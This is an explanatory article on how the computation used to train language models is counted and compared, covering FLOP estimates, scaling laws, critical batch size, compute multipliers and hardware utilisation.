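# Measuring and cutting the computation used to train language models

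## How a training run spends its computation

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until it predicts a very large body of text well, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Pretraining consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and some published runs have needed close to 10²⁵ of them. Anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can estimate this number before the run starts. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the machine, it is a natural measure of training efficiency, though not the only one.

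### Tokens, steps and loss

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Swiss universities with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 3,000 words. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The layers multiply the vector by large matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger Apertus model has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters.

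In each training step, the model takes in a batch of tokens and predicts the next token at every position (the forward pass). The training software compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error (the backward pass). An optimizer then slightly adjusts all the parameters at once.

The number of steps is a poor measure of a training run's computation, because batches vary widely in size. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 1.1 million steps to train on 15 trillion tokens. Its batches held 8.4 million tokens at first. The team doubled the batch size after 4.4 trillion tokens, so each later step required twice as much arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese laboratory's large open-weight models, describes batches of up to 94.4 million tokens.

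Researchers measure the result of a training run as loss. At each position, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 0.69 if it was one half. Researchers report the average over text that the model did not train on. An average loss of 2.4 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 9% as a geometric mean, which a few very bad guesses can lower a lot.

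Loss per token has an awkward property: it depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers convert the loss from natural logarithms to bits and spread it over the bytes of the original text:

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

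Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 and its tokens average four bytes, while another has a loss of 2.4 and its tokens average five. The first scores 0.72 bits per byte and the second 0.69, so the second predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Bits per byte still depends heavily on the text. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a company that trains coding models, the same DeepSeek model scores 0.202 bits per byte on private computer code and 0.404 on recent research papers, because code is more predictable.

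### FLOPs and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The plural, FLOPs, measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Many authors confusingly write FLOP/s as FLOPS, with a capital S. An online guide, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In an hour it can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

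Chips can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in a single instruction. Some authors count that as one operation, which halves their totals. Chip makers count it as two, as does *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which calls this the standard convention.

### Where C = 6ND comes from

When a token's vector passes through a matrix in one of the model's layers, each entry of the matrix multiplies one number from the vector, and the product is added to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs, for each parameter. If the model has N parameters in such matrices, the forward pass takes 2N FLOPs per token.

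The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size where the forward pass needed one. One carries the error signal down to the layer below. The other computes how much each parameter in this matrix contributed to the error. Each costs 2 FLOPs per parameter, so the backward pass comes to 4N per token, and the whole to 6N. Over D tokens of training text, the total training compute is

C = 6ND

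The optimizer adds little computation because it runs once per step, and each step covers millions of tokens. N should exclude the table that turns each incoming token into its first vector, because the model looks the vector up without calculating anything. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the sub-networks, N counts only the active parameters.

### What the rule leaves out

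The largest omission is usually attention, the part of each layer in which a token draws information from the tokens before it. The layer compares the token's vector with those of the earlier tokens, then blends the earlier vectors according to how well they match. Both steps multiply vectors by other vectors without using any parameters, so an estimate based on N leaves them out. The computation they require per token also grows with the length of the sequence. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts it at 6nd FLOPs per token per layer, forward and backward together, where n is the sequence length and d the width of the vectors. Some papers give twice that because they count the whole sequence for every token, while the 6nd figure counts only the earlier tokens, which on average make up half the sequence.

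A standard layer of width d has roughly 12d² parameters, which use 72d² FLOPs per token at 6 FLOPs per parameter. Attention over a sequence of n tokens increases this by a fraction of about n/(12d). The increase is small when the model is wide and the text is short, but attention accounts for most of the computation when sequences run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The output layer is the other piece that often goes missing. It turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it is an ordinary matrix, so the rule covers it as long as N includes it. Some researchers define N without any vocabulary matrices. For a small model that is a serious error, because the vocabulary does not shrink along with the rest. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written by AI agents, has an exact count for two models at a sequence length of 4,096:

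| Share of training FLOPs | 0.5 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter matrices inside the layers | 67.1% | 90.0% |
| Attention between tokens | 18.8% | 6.4% |
| Output layer | 14.1% | 3.6% |

Leaving out both attention and the output layer undercounts the computation by a third in the small model and a tenth in the larger one. The error is proportionally largest in small models, and scaling studies rely on series of these.

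Standard counts of training compute also leave out recomputation, because the mathematics of the model does not require it. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and calculate them again. Doing this for the whole model would add another forward pass and raise the computation from 6N towards 8N operations per token, a third more. Attention code commonly does it on a smaller scale. For example, *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models of single-cell data, counts the backward pass of attention as 2.5 times the forward pass instead of twice. Leaving out these extra operations makes hardware utilisation appear lower, even though the chips are busy performing them.

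The Apertus team wrote a short script that counts each operation in training its 70-billion-parameter model, giving a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. The script's total is 7% higher, and based on the dimensions in the team's report, attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The script also counts attention as if each token attended to the full sequence of 4,096 tokens, rather than only the part before it. Halving the attention count to correct for this would lower the total to about 6.5 × 10²⁴, within 4% of the rule.

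An error of that size hardly matters when someone claims a tenfold saving, but it can matter a lot in a comparison between two kinds of model. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive models, which always predict the next token, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. Attention takes a different share of the computation in each design, so they rejected the rule as too coarse and counted attention and the output layer explicitly. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also counts both. It puts the forward pass at 2 FLOPs per active parameter, including the output layer, plus attention, and the backward pass at twice the forward pass.

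### A worked example

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Magic obtained a more exact value for N by reading the shape of every matrix in the published model files and adding up the active ones. The sum was 48.85 billion. Then

C = 6 × 48.85 billion × 33 trillion = 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure about 33 times too high. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would do the correct amount of computation in a little over eleven days, though no real run sustains that speed.

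This is a low estimate. Magic's N leaves out an extra module that DeepSeek trained alongside the main model to predict one token further ahead. It also leaves out attention, which nobody outside DeepSeek can easily add back. The training sequences grew in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million, and partway through, the model switched to a sparse form of attention that skips most earlier tokens. DeepSeek's report does not give the number of tokens used in each stage. Magic used the plain rule for every model it compared because other developers also omit such details from their reports.

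### Why each further gain costs more

When researchers train a series of models with more and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve. They usually describe it with a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example, and no model can always predict which one the author chose. A sets how far the curve sits above E, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes that each compute budget is used efficiently. A fuller version has separate terms for model size and data, and researchers use it to decide how to divide the budget between them.

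Solving the formula for C gives C = (A/(L − E))^(1/a). Halving the gap between the present loss L and the floor E takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, which is a very large factor because a is small. The next halving takes the same factor again and lowers the loss by only half as much.

Wang and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models of several sizes at each of five budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, and estimated the lowest loss each budget could reach. Their fit is L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618), where L is the loss and C is the budget in FLOPs, with no floor term. The following figures for equal reductions in loss come from that curve.

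| Loss | Training compute (FLOPs) | Extra FLOPs for the last 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2.4 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2.2 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |

Each reduction of 0.2 in the loss takes about four times as many operations as the one before. The last row lies beyond the budgets used in the fit. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 13%, and halving the loss would take roughly 74,000 times the compute. The loss must have a floor above zero, so the curve, if extended far enough, will underestimate the compute needed for further reductions. Wang and colleagues left the floor out to keep their numbers comparable with earlier work.

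Magic's results cover much larger runs. On research papers, its model reached 0.463 bits per byte with 1.12 × 10²² FLOPs. Using fourteen times as much computation lowered this to 0.407, and a further tenfold increase lowered it to 0.383. The improvement per tenfold increase was roughly half as large in the second step as in the first. This slowdown is sharper than a pure power law would give and about what one would expect near a floor, but three points are too few to rule out that the largest run was just less well tuned. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which much of the later work on scaling builds on, also reported a bend, with straight-line fits to its smallest, middle and largest runs leading to different projections.

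By the same arithmetic, small improvements in method are valuable. On the curve of Wang and colleagues, a change that lowers the loss by 1% without using more compute is equivalent to adding about 18% more compute. As the curve flattens, it takes more additional compute to match a given reduction in loss.

Researchers disagree about what counts as "no extra cost". In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) calls the C in these formulas "logical compute" because it describes the model's arithmetic and omits most details of how a machine performs it. Researchers who count operations see that omission as a strength, and judge a run by the loss it reaches per FLOP. Those who count time and money reply that developers pay for chips and hours, so a method that saves FLOPs but runs slowly may save nothing. Those who treat data as the scarce input expect good text to run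 out before compute does, and ask how much a model learns from each token.

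## The case for measuring efficiency in operations

Suppose two laboratories train the same model on the same text in the same order, one on new chips with carefully tuned software, the other on old chips with poorly tuned software. The first may finish ten times sooner, but both perform the same operations and, apart from small random differences, end with the same loss. Researchers who count operations consider this the same training method in both laboratories, and think a measure of the method should give both the same score.

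Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the rule C = 6ND. The operations the model required used only 21% of the chips' peak speed, a share called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Doubling the MFU would have halved the training time without changing the operation count or the resulting model.

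### A count that anyone can repeat

Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni made an early case for measuring efficiency in floating-point operations in *Green AI* (2019). They worried that AI researchers were improving accuracy by using ever more computation, which increased carbon emissions and put researchers without large budgets at a disadvantage. They wanted papers to report efficiency next to accuracy, and they recommended counting floating-point operations because this avoided the problems of other measures. Carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, electricity use depends on the chip, and running time depends on both the chip and whatever else the machine is doing. A parameter count ignores how much work the model does with each parameter. They conceded that a count of operations ignores memory.

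Operation counts can also be added across the stages of a project. *Green AI* breaks the computation behind a research result into the amount needed to process one example, the number of examples and the number of experiments. Multiplying these gives a total in FLOPs for each stage, and the totals can be summed. Hours are harder to add because the number of chips can change between stages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a main pretraining phase of 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 chips, followed by two shorter phases on longer texts. The second of these ran on 4,096 chips, so each hour of it used half as much hardware time. With 34.7 billion active parameters, the main phase took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and the later phases added at least 7 × 10²³. The second figure is a minimum because 6ND leaves out attention.

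Outsiders can do this arithmetic as well, as Magic did for DeepSeek's model, without knowing how well the developer's cluster ran.

Microsoft AI prefers to compare model designs by FLOPs rather than training time because engineers have spent years speeding up the software for established designs, while a new one starts with rough code. Comparing training times therefore favours the old design even when the new one learns more from each operation. Counting FLOPs compares the two as if engineers had put equal effort into both. This assumes that more work on the new design's software will make it run faster. Some designs run slowly because nobody has optimised them yet, and others because they suit the chips badly, and an operation count can't distinguish between these causes.

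### Loss as a function of compute

These reasons would be enough to justify measuring training compute in FLOPs, but Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave a stronger one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of very different sizes and found that loss fell as a power of compute when they divided the compute well between model size and training length. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. A model's depth and width mattered little if its number of parameters stayed the same. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Other researchers later overturned the paper's advice on how to divide a compute budget, but kept the idea that loss is a smooth function of compute.

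A developer can therefore use small runs to predict what a large run will probably achieve. No such curve exists for hours in general, because a new chip or a software update would shift it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) stresses that these laws have carried over well to new architectures, number formats and sparse models. The paper also separates the model's arithmetic from the physical burden of performing it, much as Lu does, so its case for predictability applies only to the arithmetic.

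Recent evidence comes from much larger models. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the loss throughout a run as well as at its end. They built on two 2025 papers, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* by Qiu, Xiao and colleagues and *Scaling with Collapse* by Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues. Both had found that loss curves from models of different sizes have nearly the same shape after rescaling if every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. In one test, Bu and colleagues used runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%.

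Bu and colleagues then made a forecast for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, using curves from Microsoft's small models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints (saved copies of the model). MAI-Base-2's training run used about 130 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. The forecast's error on the other 92 checkpoints averaged 0.34% and was at most 0.68%. The end point of the forecast came from a scaling law that Microsoft had fitted, so Bu and colleagues independently tested only the path towards it.

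Reflection likewise reports that Beam's final loss matched the prediction from its smaller models, over four orders of magnitude in compute.

### Why steps mislead

A training run with more steps may use less compute than one with fewer, as is the case among three recent models. The token and step counts for Beam are based on the assumption that Reflection kept the batch size it used during the warm-up period, when 3,547 steps covered 178.5 billion tokens.

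| Model | Tokens per step | Steps | FLOPs (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 8.4 million, later doubled | 1.1 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-1 | 134 million | 224,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam | 50 million | 473,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

MAI-Base-1, the pretrained model under MAI-Thinking-1, trained for a fifth as many steps as Apertus but used almost the same compute. Beam trained for twice as many steps as MAI-Base-1 and used about half the compute.

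Measuring efficiency in steps would be harmless if doubling the batch size always halved the number of steps, because the total number of tokens, and so the compute, would stay the same. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and OpenAI's Dota team worked out when this holds.

The backward pass computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the optimizer moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient is a noisy estimate because it is computed from a sample of text. With a small batch, most of the estimate is noise, and doubling the batch makes each step nearly twice as useful. With a very large batch, the estimate is already close to the true gradient, so the extra examples are mostly wasted. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two cases. McCandlish and his co-authors found that they could estimate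 it roughly by adding up the variance of the gradient over all the parameters and dividing by the squared length of the average gradient.

Suppose a model has to reach a certain loss. Let S be the number of steps it takes and E the number of examples it processes, which for a language model means tokens. (This E has nothing to do with the floor in the scaling law.) Smin is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and Emin the number of examples needed with a tiny one. The critical batch size Bcrit is Emin/Smin. For a batch of size B, the model of the noise gives

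S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

Moving the 1 to the other side and multiplying the two equations makes the batch size drop out:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

A run can approach the minimum number of steps or the minimum number of examples only by using far more of the other. At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 1, so the run uses twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

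| Batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Tokens ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| One quarter of critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Four times critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

For a given model, compute is proportional to tokens, so the last column also gives the compute. Take a model with a billion parameters that needs at least 50,000 steps and at least 100 billion tokens to reach its target loss. Its critical batch size is 2 million tokens. Training at that batch size takes 100,000 steps, 200 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. With a batch of 20 million tokens, the same model uses 5.5 times the compute to reach the same loss, because it processes 1.1 trillion tokens, even though it takes 45% fewer steps (55,000).

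An operation count exposes this false saving, but it can mislead when batch sizes differ. A new recipe that trains at a quarter of the critical batch size will seem 1.6 times as efficient as an old one that trains at the critical size, even if they are otherwise identical. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the compute of each run by (1 + B/Bcrit), which gives the compute the run would have needed with a very small batch. Few comparisons that developers publish today include this correction. Minimising the operation count alone would also favour tiny batches and runs longer than any developer would accept.

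### What later work changed about batch size

Kaplan and colleagues thought the critical batch size depended only on the loss, doubling each time the loss fell by 13%, and estimated it at one or two million tokens for their best models. By that standard, the batches of 50 to 134 million tokens in current runs look very wasteful.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues tested the claim in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) by varying model size and data separately, using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. More data raised the critical batch size, while a larger model on the same data hardly changed it, even though a larger model has a lower loss. In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data and not with model size. Runs on tens of trillions of tokens can therefore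 use far larger batches than the runs of 2020 could. But a batch of 134 million tokens may still be above the critical size, in which case some of MAI-Base-1's operations made training faster instead of lowering the loss.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues doubted the estimate from gradient noise because it rests on strong assumptions, so they measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took a partly trained model, continued training copies of it with different batch sizes and looked for the size at which the loss began to worsen. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off, so they started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. A billion-parameter model trained this way reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. It processed as many tokens as before,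 so it used the same compute, and the gain was almost entirely in training time.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues traced much of the instability that many practitioners blamed on very small batches to an optimizer setting. The common optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and developers usually fix the length of those averages in steps. When the researchers fixed the length in tokens instead, training was stable even with batches of a single sequence, which did at least as well per FLOP as larger ones. The theoretical prediction that small batches waste no compute therefore seems to hold.

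Comparisons of batch sizes also depend on the optimizer's settings, since a batch size can look inefficient merely because its learning rate, the size of the optimizer's adjustments, is wrong. Reflection predicts the best peak learning rate from model size, number of tokens and batch size. In its formula, the rate is proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

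### The compute multiplier

Once a developer has a curve of loss against compute, it can express any improvement as an amount of compute. Let f be the scaling law of the old recipe, the baseline. A new recipe uses compute C′ and reaches loss L′. Reading the baseline's curve backwards gives f⁻¹(L′), the compute with which the old recipe would have reached the same loss. The compute multiplier is the ratio of the two:

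compute multiplier = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

If the new recipe needs 10²² FLOPs to reach a loss that the baseline reaches with 1.3 × 10²², the multiplier is 1.3. A value below 1 means the new recipe is worse. Microsoft AI calls this quantity "efficiency gain" and sometimes calculates it from training time instead of FLOPs. Reflection calls it "compute efficiency".

The law that Microsoft AI published for MAI-Base-2 in October 2026, which Bu and colleagues reprint, makes a good worked example:

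L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

L is a weighted validation loss. At 10²² FLOPs, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is 1.124, of which 0.696 is the floor and 0.428 is the part that more compute can still remove. Suppose a new recipe reaches 1.114 with the same compute. The removable part is now 0.418. To get there, the old recipe would need (0.428/0.418)^(1/0.177) times as much compute, which is 1.14 times. At larger budgets the same improvement of 0.01 is worth more:

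| Training compute (FLOPs) | Baseline loss | Part above the floor | Multiplier for a loss 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.124 | 0.428 | 1.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.885 | 0.189 | 1.36 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.804 | 0.108 | 1.73 |

The last row is roughly the size of the MAI-Base-2 run itself, with 80 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens.

This conversion also magnifies errors. At the scale of the last row, an error of 0.3% in the forecast loss corresponds to an error of about 14% in compute, so a multiplier of 1.1 from a single large run may be only forecast error. The result also depends on the estimated floor, and more strongly as the loss approaches it.

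A change's multiplier also depends on the kind of text used to measure it. Microsoft AI compared versions of its model with 256 and 1,024 sub-networks per mixture-of-experts layer, with each token using eight of them. The larger number had a weighted average multiplier of about 1.35, but the multiplier was 1.41 on general-knowledge text and only 1.13 on multilingual text. A laboratory that cared mostly about translation would have valued the change much less.

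The multiplier also depends on the amount of compute, C. If two recipes approach the same floor with different exponents, α for the old and α′ for the new, the multiplier is proportional to C^(α′/α − 1), so it grows without limit as C increases when α′ is larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times at 10²⁵. By the formula, an exponent only 11% larger would produce that increase.

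An efficiency multiplier is meaningful only together with its baseline and the amount of compute used to measure it. Gundlach and Fogelson (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they added up the gains from individual innovations at low compute, they could account for less than a factor of 100. Experiments suggested that much of the remainder came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformers that nearly all language models now use. This dependence on baseline and compute is a bigger problem for broad claims about historical progress than for the measure itself. A developer choosing between two training recipes is comparing against last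 month's model, at the compute budget of the next run.

### Scaling ladders at Microsoft AI and Reflection

No developer has enough compute to try every idea at full size, so developers test promising changes on small models first. Testing at a single small size isn't enough, because the benefits of many changes shrink as compute grows. Developers therefore build a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe, and train each size with and without the change.

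In Microsoft AI's ladder, the number of layers determines nearly everything else about a model, including its width, so the models keep the same proportions as they grow. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the full-size design has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. All the models in an experiment train on the same number of tokens per parameter. To test a change, the team fits a scaling law to the baseline models and computes the changed model's multiplier at each size. It adopts changes whose multipliers stay above 1 as compute rises and uses the updated recipe as the next baseline.

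These tests measure loss on nearly 40 private sets of text. Code gets 50% of the weight, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. Microsoft AI prefers loss to the share of questions answered correctly because loss takes little computation to measure, and because small models often fail multiple-choice tests for lack of practice with the format. The weights reflect a choice about what the model is for, and different changes would pass the tests if the weights were different.

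Dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero during training, was one of the changes that passed. Developers rarely use much of it in pretraining, but a rate of 15% improved results on the ladder. Microsoft AI also tried putting mixture-of-experts sub-networks in every layer instead of every second one. That version had a multiplier of 0.94, so the baseline reached the same loss with 6% less compute. Adding a sub-network that every token passes through raised the multiplier to 1.03, but Microsoft AI kept its own layout because the alternative ran more slowly.

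Reflection uses a similar method with more explicit rules. It tests models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, though it has found little useful signal below half a billion. It accepts a change that reliably raises the multiplier across sizes, if training stays stable and results on practical tasks don't get worse. It ignores differences of 5% or less, since random starting parameters and data sampling can produce them by chance. This threshold is small, since 5% of compute at 10²² FLOPs corresponds to less than 0.004 in the loss on Microsoft's curve.

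Small gains can interfere with each other. Ten changes worth 6% each would combine to a factor of 1.79 if they were independent, but two of them may fix the same weakness. Reflection therefore periodically trains the next-larger model with a bundle of many accepted proposals. If the result matches the projection, the bundle becomes the new baseline.

The small runs use little compute by comparison. A Microsoft model with 2.6 billion active parameters, trained on 200 tokens per parameter, takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or roughly an eight-hundredth of the main pretraining run. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports that a whole ladder, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The ladder was built to predict the results of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it used less than 1% of their combined training compute.

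Still, the small runs only partly resemble the large one. Microsoft AI tests most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, while its main run had about 860. It has also seen one data mixture beat another in small runs and lose at full size. Reflection adjusts the data so that small models repeat it as often as the large one will. A finished model that reaches its predicted loss, as Beam did, supports the recipe as a whole. It can't show that each accepted change was right, because nobody trains a second full-size model without that change.

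Reflection also applies the same test to changes in number format, but an operation count misses any speedup they bring. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic leaves the number of operations unchanged, and the coarser numbers are unlikely to lower the loss. The multiplier for such a change is therefore normally 1 at best, even if the chips finish the run in far less time.

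## The case for measuring efficiency in time and money

A laboratory that rents 8,000 chips for a month pays the same whether the chips are multiplying matrices or waiting for data. If a new method avoids a tenth of the operations but the run takes just as long, the laboratory saves a little electricity at most. Researchers who measure efficiency in time and money accept that loss falls predictably with compute, but they object that developers buy chip-hours and energy rather than FLOPs. The number of FLOPs developers get from a chip-hour differs so much between methods that ranking methods by operations can give the wrong order.

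The conversion is simple:

chip-hours = C ÷ (achieved FLOP/s per chip × 3,600)

DeepSeek V4 Pro took an estimated 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. On chips that each achieve 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a run of that size takes about 2.7 million chip-hours. At half that speed, it takes 5.4 million. If a chip-hour costs $3, the slower run costs $8 million more and produces the same model. Both speeds are realistic for current hardware. Nvidia's GB200 chip has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the faster run uses 40% of the peak and the slower one 20%. Microsoft AI sustained roughly 20% when it trained MAI-Base-1.

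Energy can be calculated the same way. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* divides the operation count by the FLOPs a system delivers per joule. If each chip and its share of the cooling together draw one kilowatt, the faster run uses 2.7 gigawatt-hours. The slower run uses somewhat less than twice as much, because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one.

### Why equal operation counts take unequal time

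A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do anything with them. Engineers estimate the time of an operation with the roofline model, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) applies to models answering users:

time = the larger of (FLOPs ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

On an H100, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 137 billion FLOPs, or 139 microseconds at peak speed. Adding them takes only 17 million FLOPs, 1/8,192 as many, but more than a fifth of the time, because the chip still has to read both matrices and write the result. That is about 100 million bytes in all, which takes 30 microseconds to move at the chip's memory bandwidth of about 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

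Language models contain many light operations of this kind, such as the normalisation steps that keep vectors at a standard size. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) found that different operations with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in running time. For an image-recognition network, memory traffic predicted training time better than FLOPs did, though still imperfectly. However, running time rose in proportion to FLOPs when the matrices being multiplied had about 4,096 rows or more. This supports using FLOP counts for large language models, which spend most of their FLOPs on big matrices.

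Inbar and Sernau (2024), in *Time Matters*, applied the same objection to scaling laws. They tried to predict how many tokens per second a language model would process from its design alone, and found that the amount of data copied to and from memory was a much stronger predictor than FLOPs. A scaling law that used the predicted speed forecast the final loss about as accurately as one that used measured running times. They argue that a developer with a fixed budget should look for designs that run fast, because a faster model can be trained on more text for the same money.

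A layer also cannot start until the layer below it has finished, while the work inside a layer can run in parallel. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared image models enlarged by adding layers or by widening them. A 48-layer model and a much wider, shallower one had similar FLOPs and parameter counts. The deep model was clearly the better choice when judged by FLOPs or parameter count, but not when judged by speed. They also cite work in which splitting matrices into smaller factors removed up to 75% of a network's FLOPs, and other work in which such splitting made networks slower, because graphics chips handle one large multiplication better than several small ones. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) had already reported hours instead of FLOPs because parallel operations take much less time than sequential ones.

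The same reversal appears in language models. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters with very different shapes. Deep, narrow models reached a given loss with fewer FLOPs, and wide, shallow ones reached it with fewer chip-hours. The researchers think the second result probably came from their software, which split each layer's matrices across several chips. This suits wide layers. Placing different layers on different chips, which they did not do, might have suited deep models better.

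The choice of unit may change the recommended model size. Liu (2026), in *Time is Not Compute*, trained more than 70 models on a consumer graphics card, with time limits from five minutes to 24 hours. The best model size grew as the 0.60 power of the time allowed, while the standard result for FLOPs is a power of about 0.50. At ten times the budget, the best model is therefore about four times as large if the budget is measured in time, and about three times as large if it is measured in FLOPs. This is weak evidence about large clusters, because the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.07 and the models had at most about a billion parameters.

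### Utilisation and goodput

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures how much of the purchased speed goes into the model's own arithmetic. For a batch of B tokens, a step time of t seconds and n chips with peak speed F,

MFU = 6NB ÷ (n × F × t)

One training step of MAI-Base-1 processes 134 million tokens and takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. Its 8,192 chips would finish the step in 1.4 seconds at peak speed, but they need almost seven seconds at an MFU of 20%.

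When Microsoft AI calculates model FLOPs utilization (MFU), it includes attention in the numerator and leaves out recomputed operations. It divides by the chips' 16-bit peak, even though much of the arithmetic runs in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Laboratories that calculate MFU differently can report the same figure while their chips are busy to different degrees.

Much of the missing 80% goes to memory traffic. In an earlier version of the model, one routine for distributing tokens used only 10% of the available memory bandwidth. Rewriting the routine raised that figure to about 80%, which alone made the whole training run 3% faster.

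Communication between chips also takes time. Chips that process different parts of a batch have to combine their gradients at every step, and mixture-of-experts models also send tokens from chip to chip. When Microsoft AI enlarged its model from 23 to 35 billion active parameters, it first saved memory by storing a smaller share of the parameters on each chip. The chips then spent so long collecting parameters from one another that the network limited the speed of the backward pass. Microsoft AI later moved other data to the host computers' memory, which freed enough room on the chips to go back to storing a larger share of the parameters on each one.

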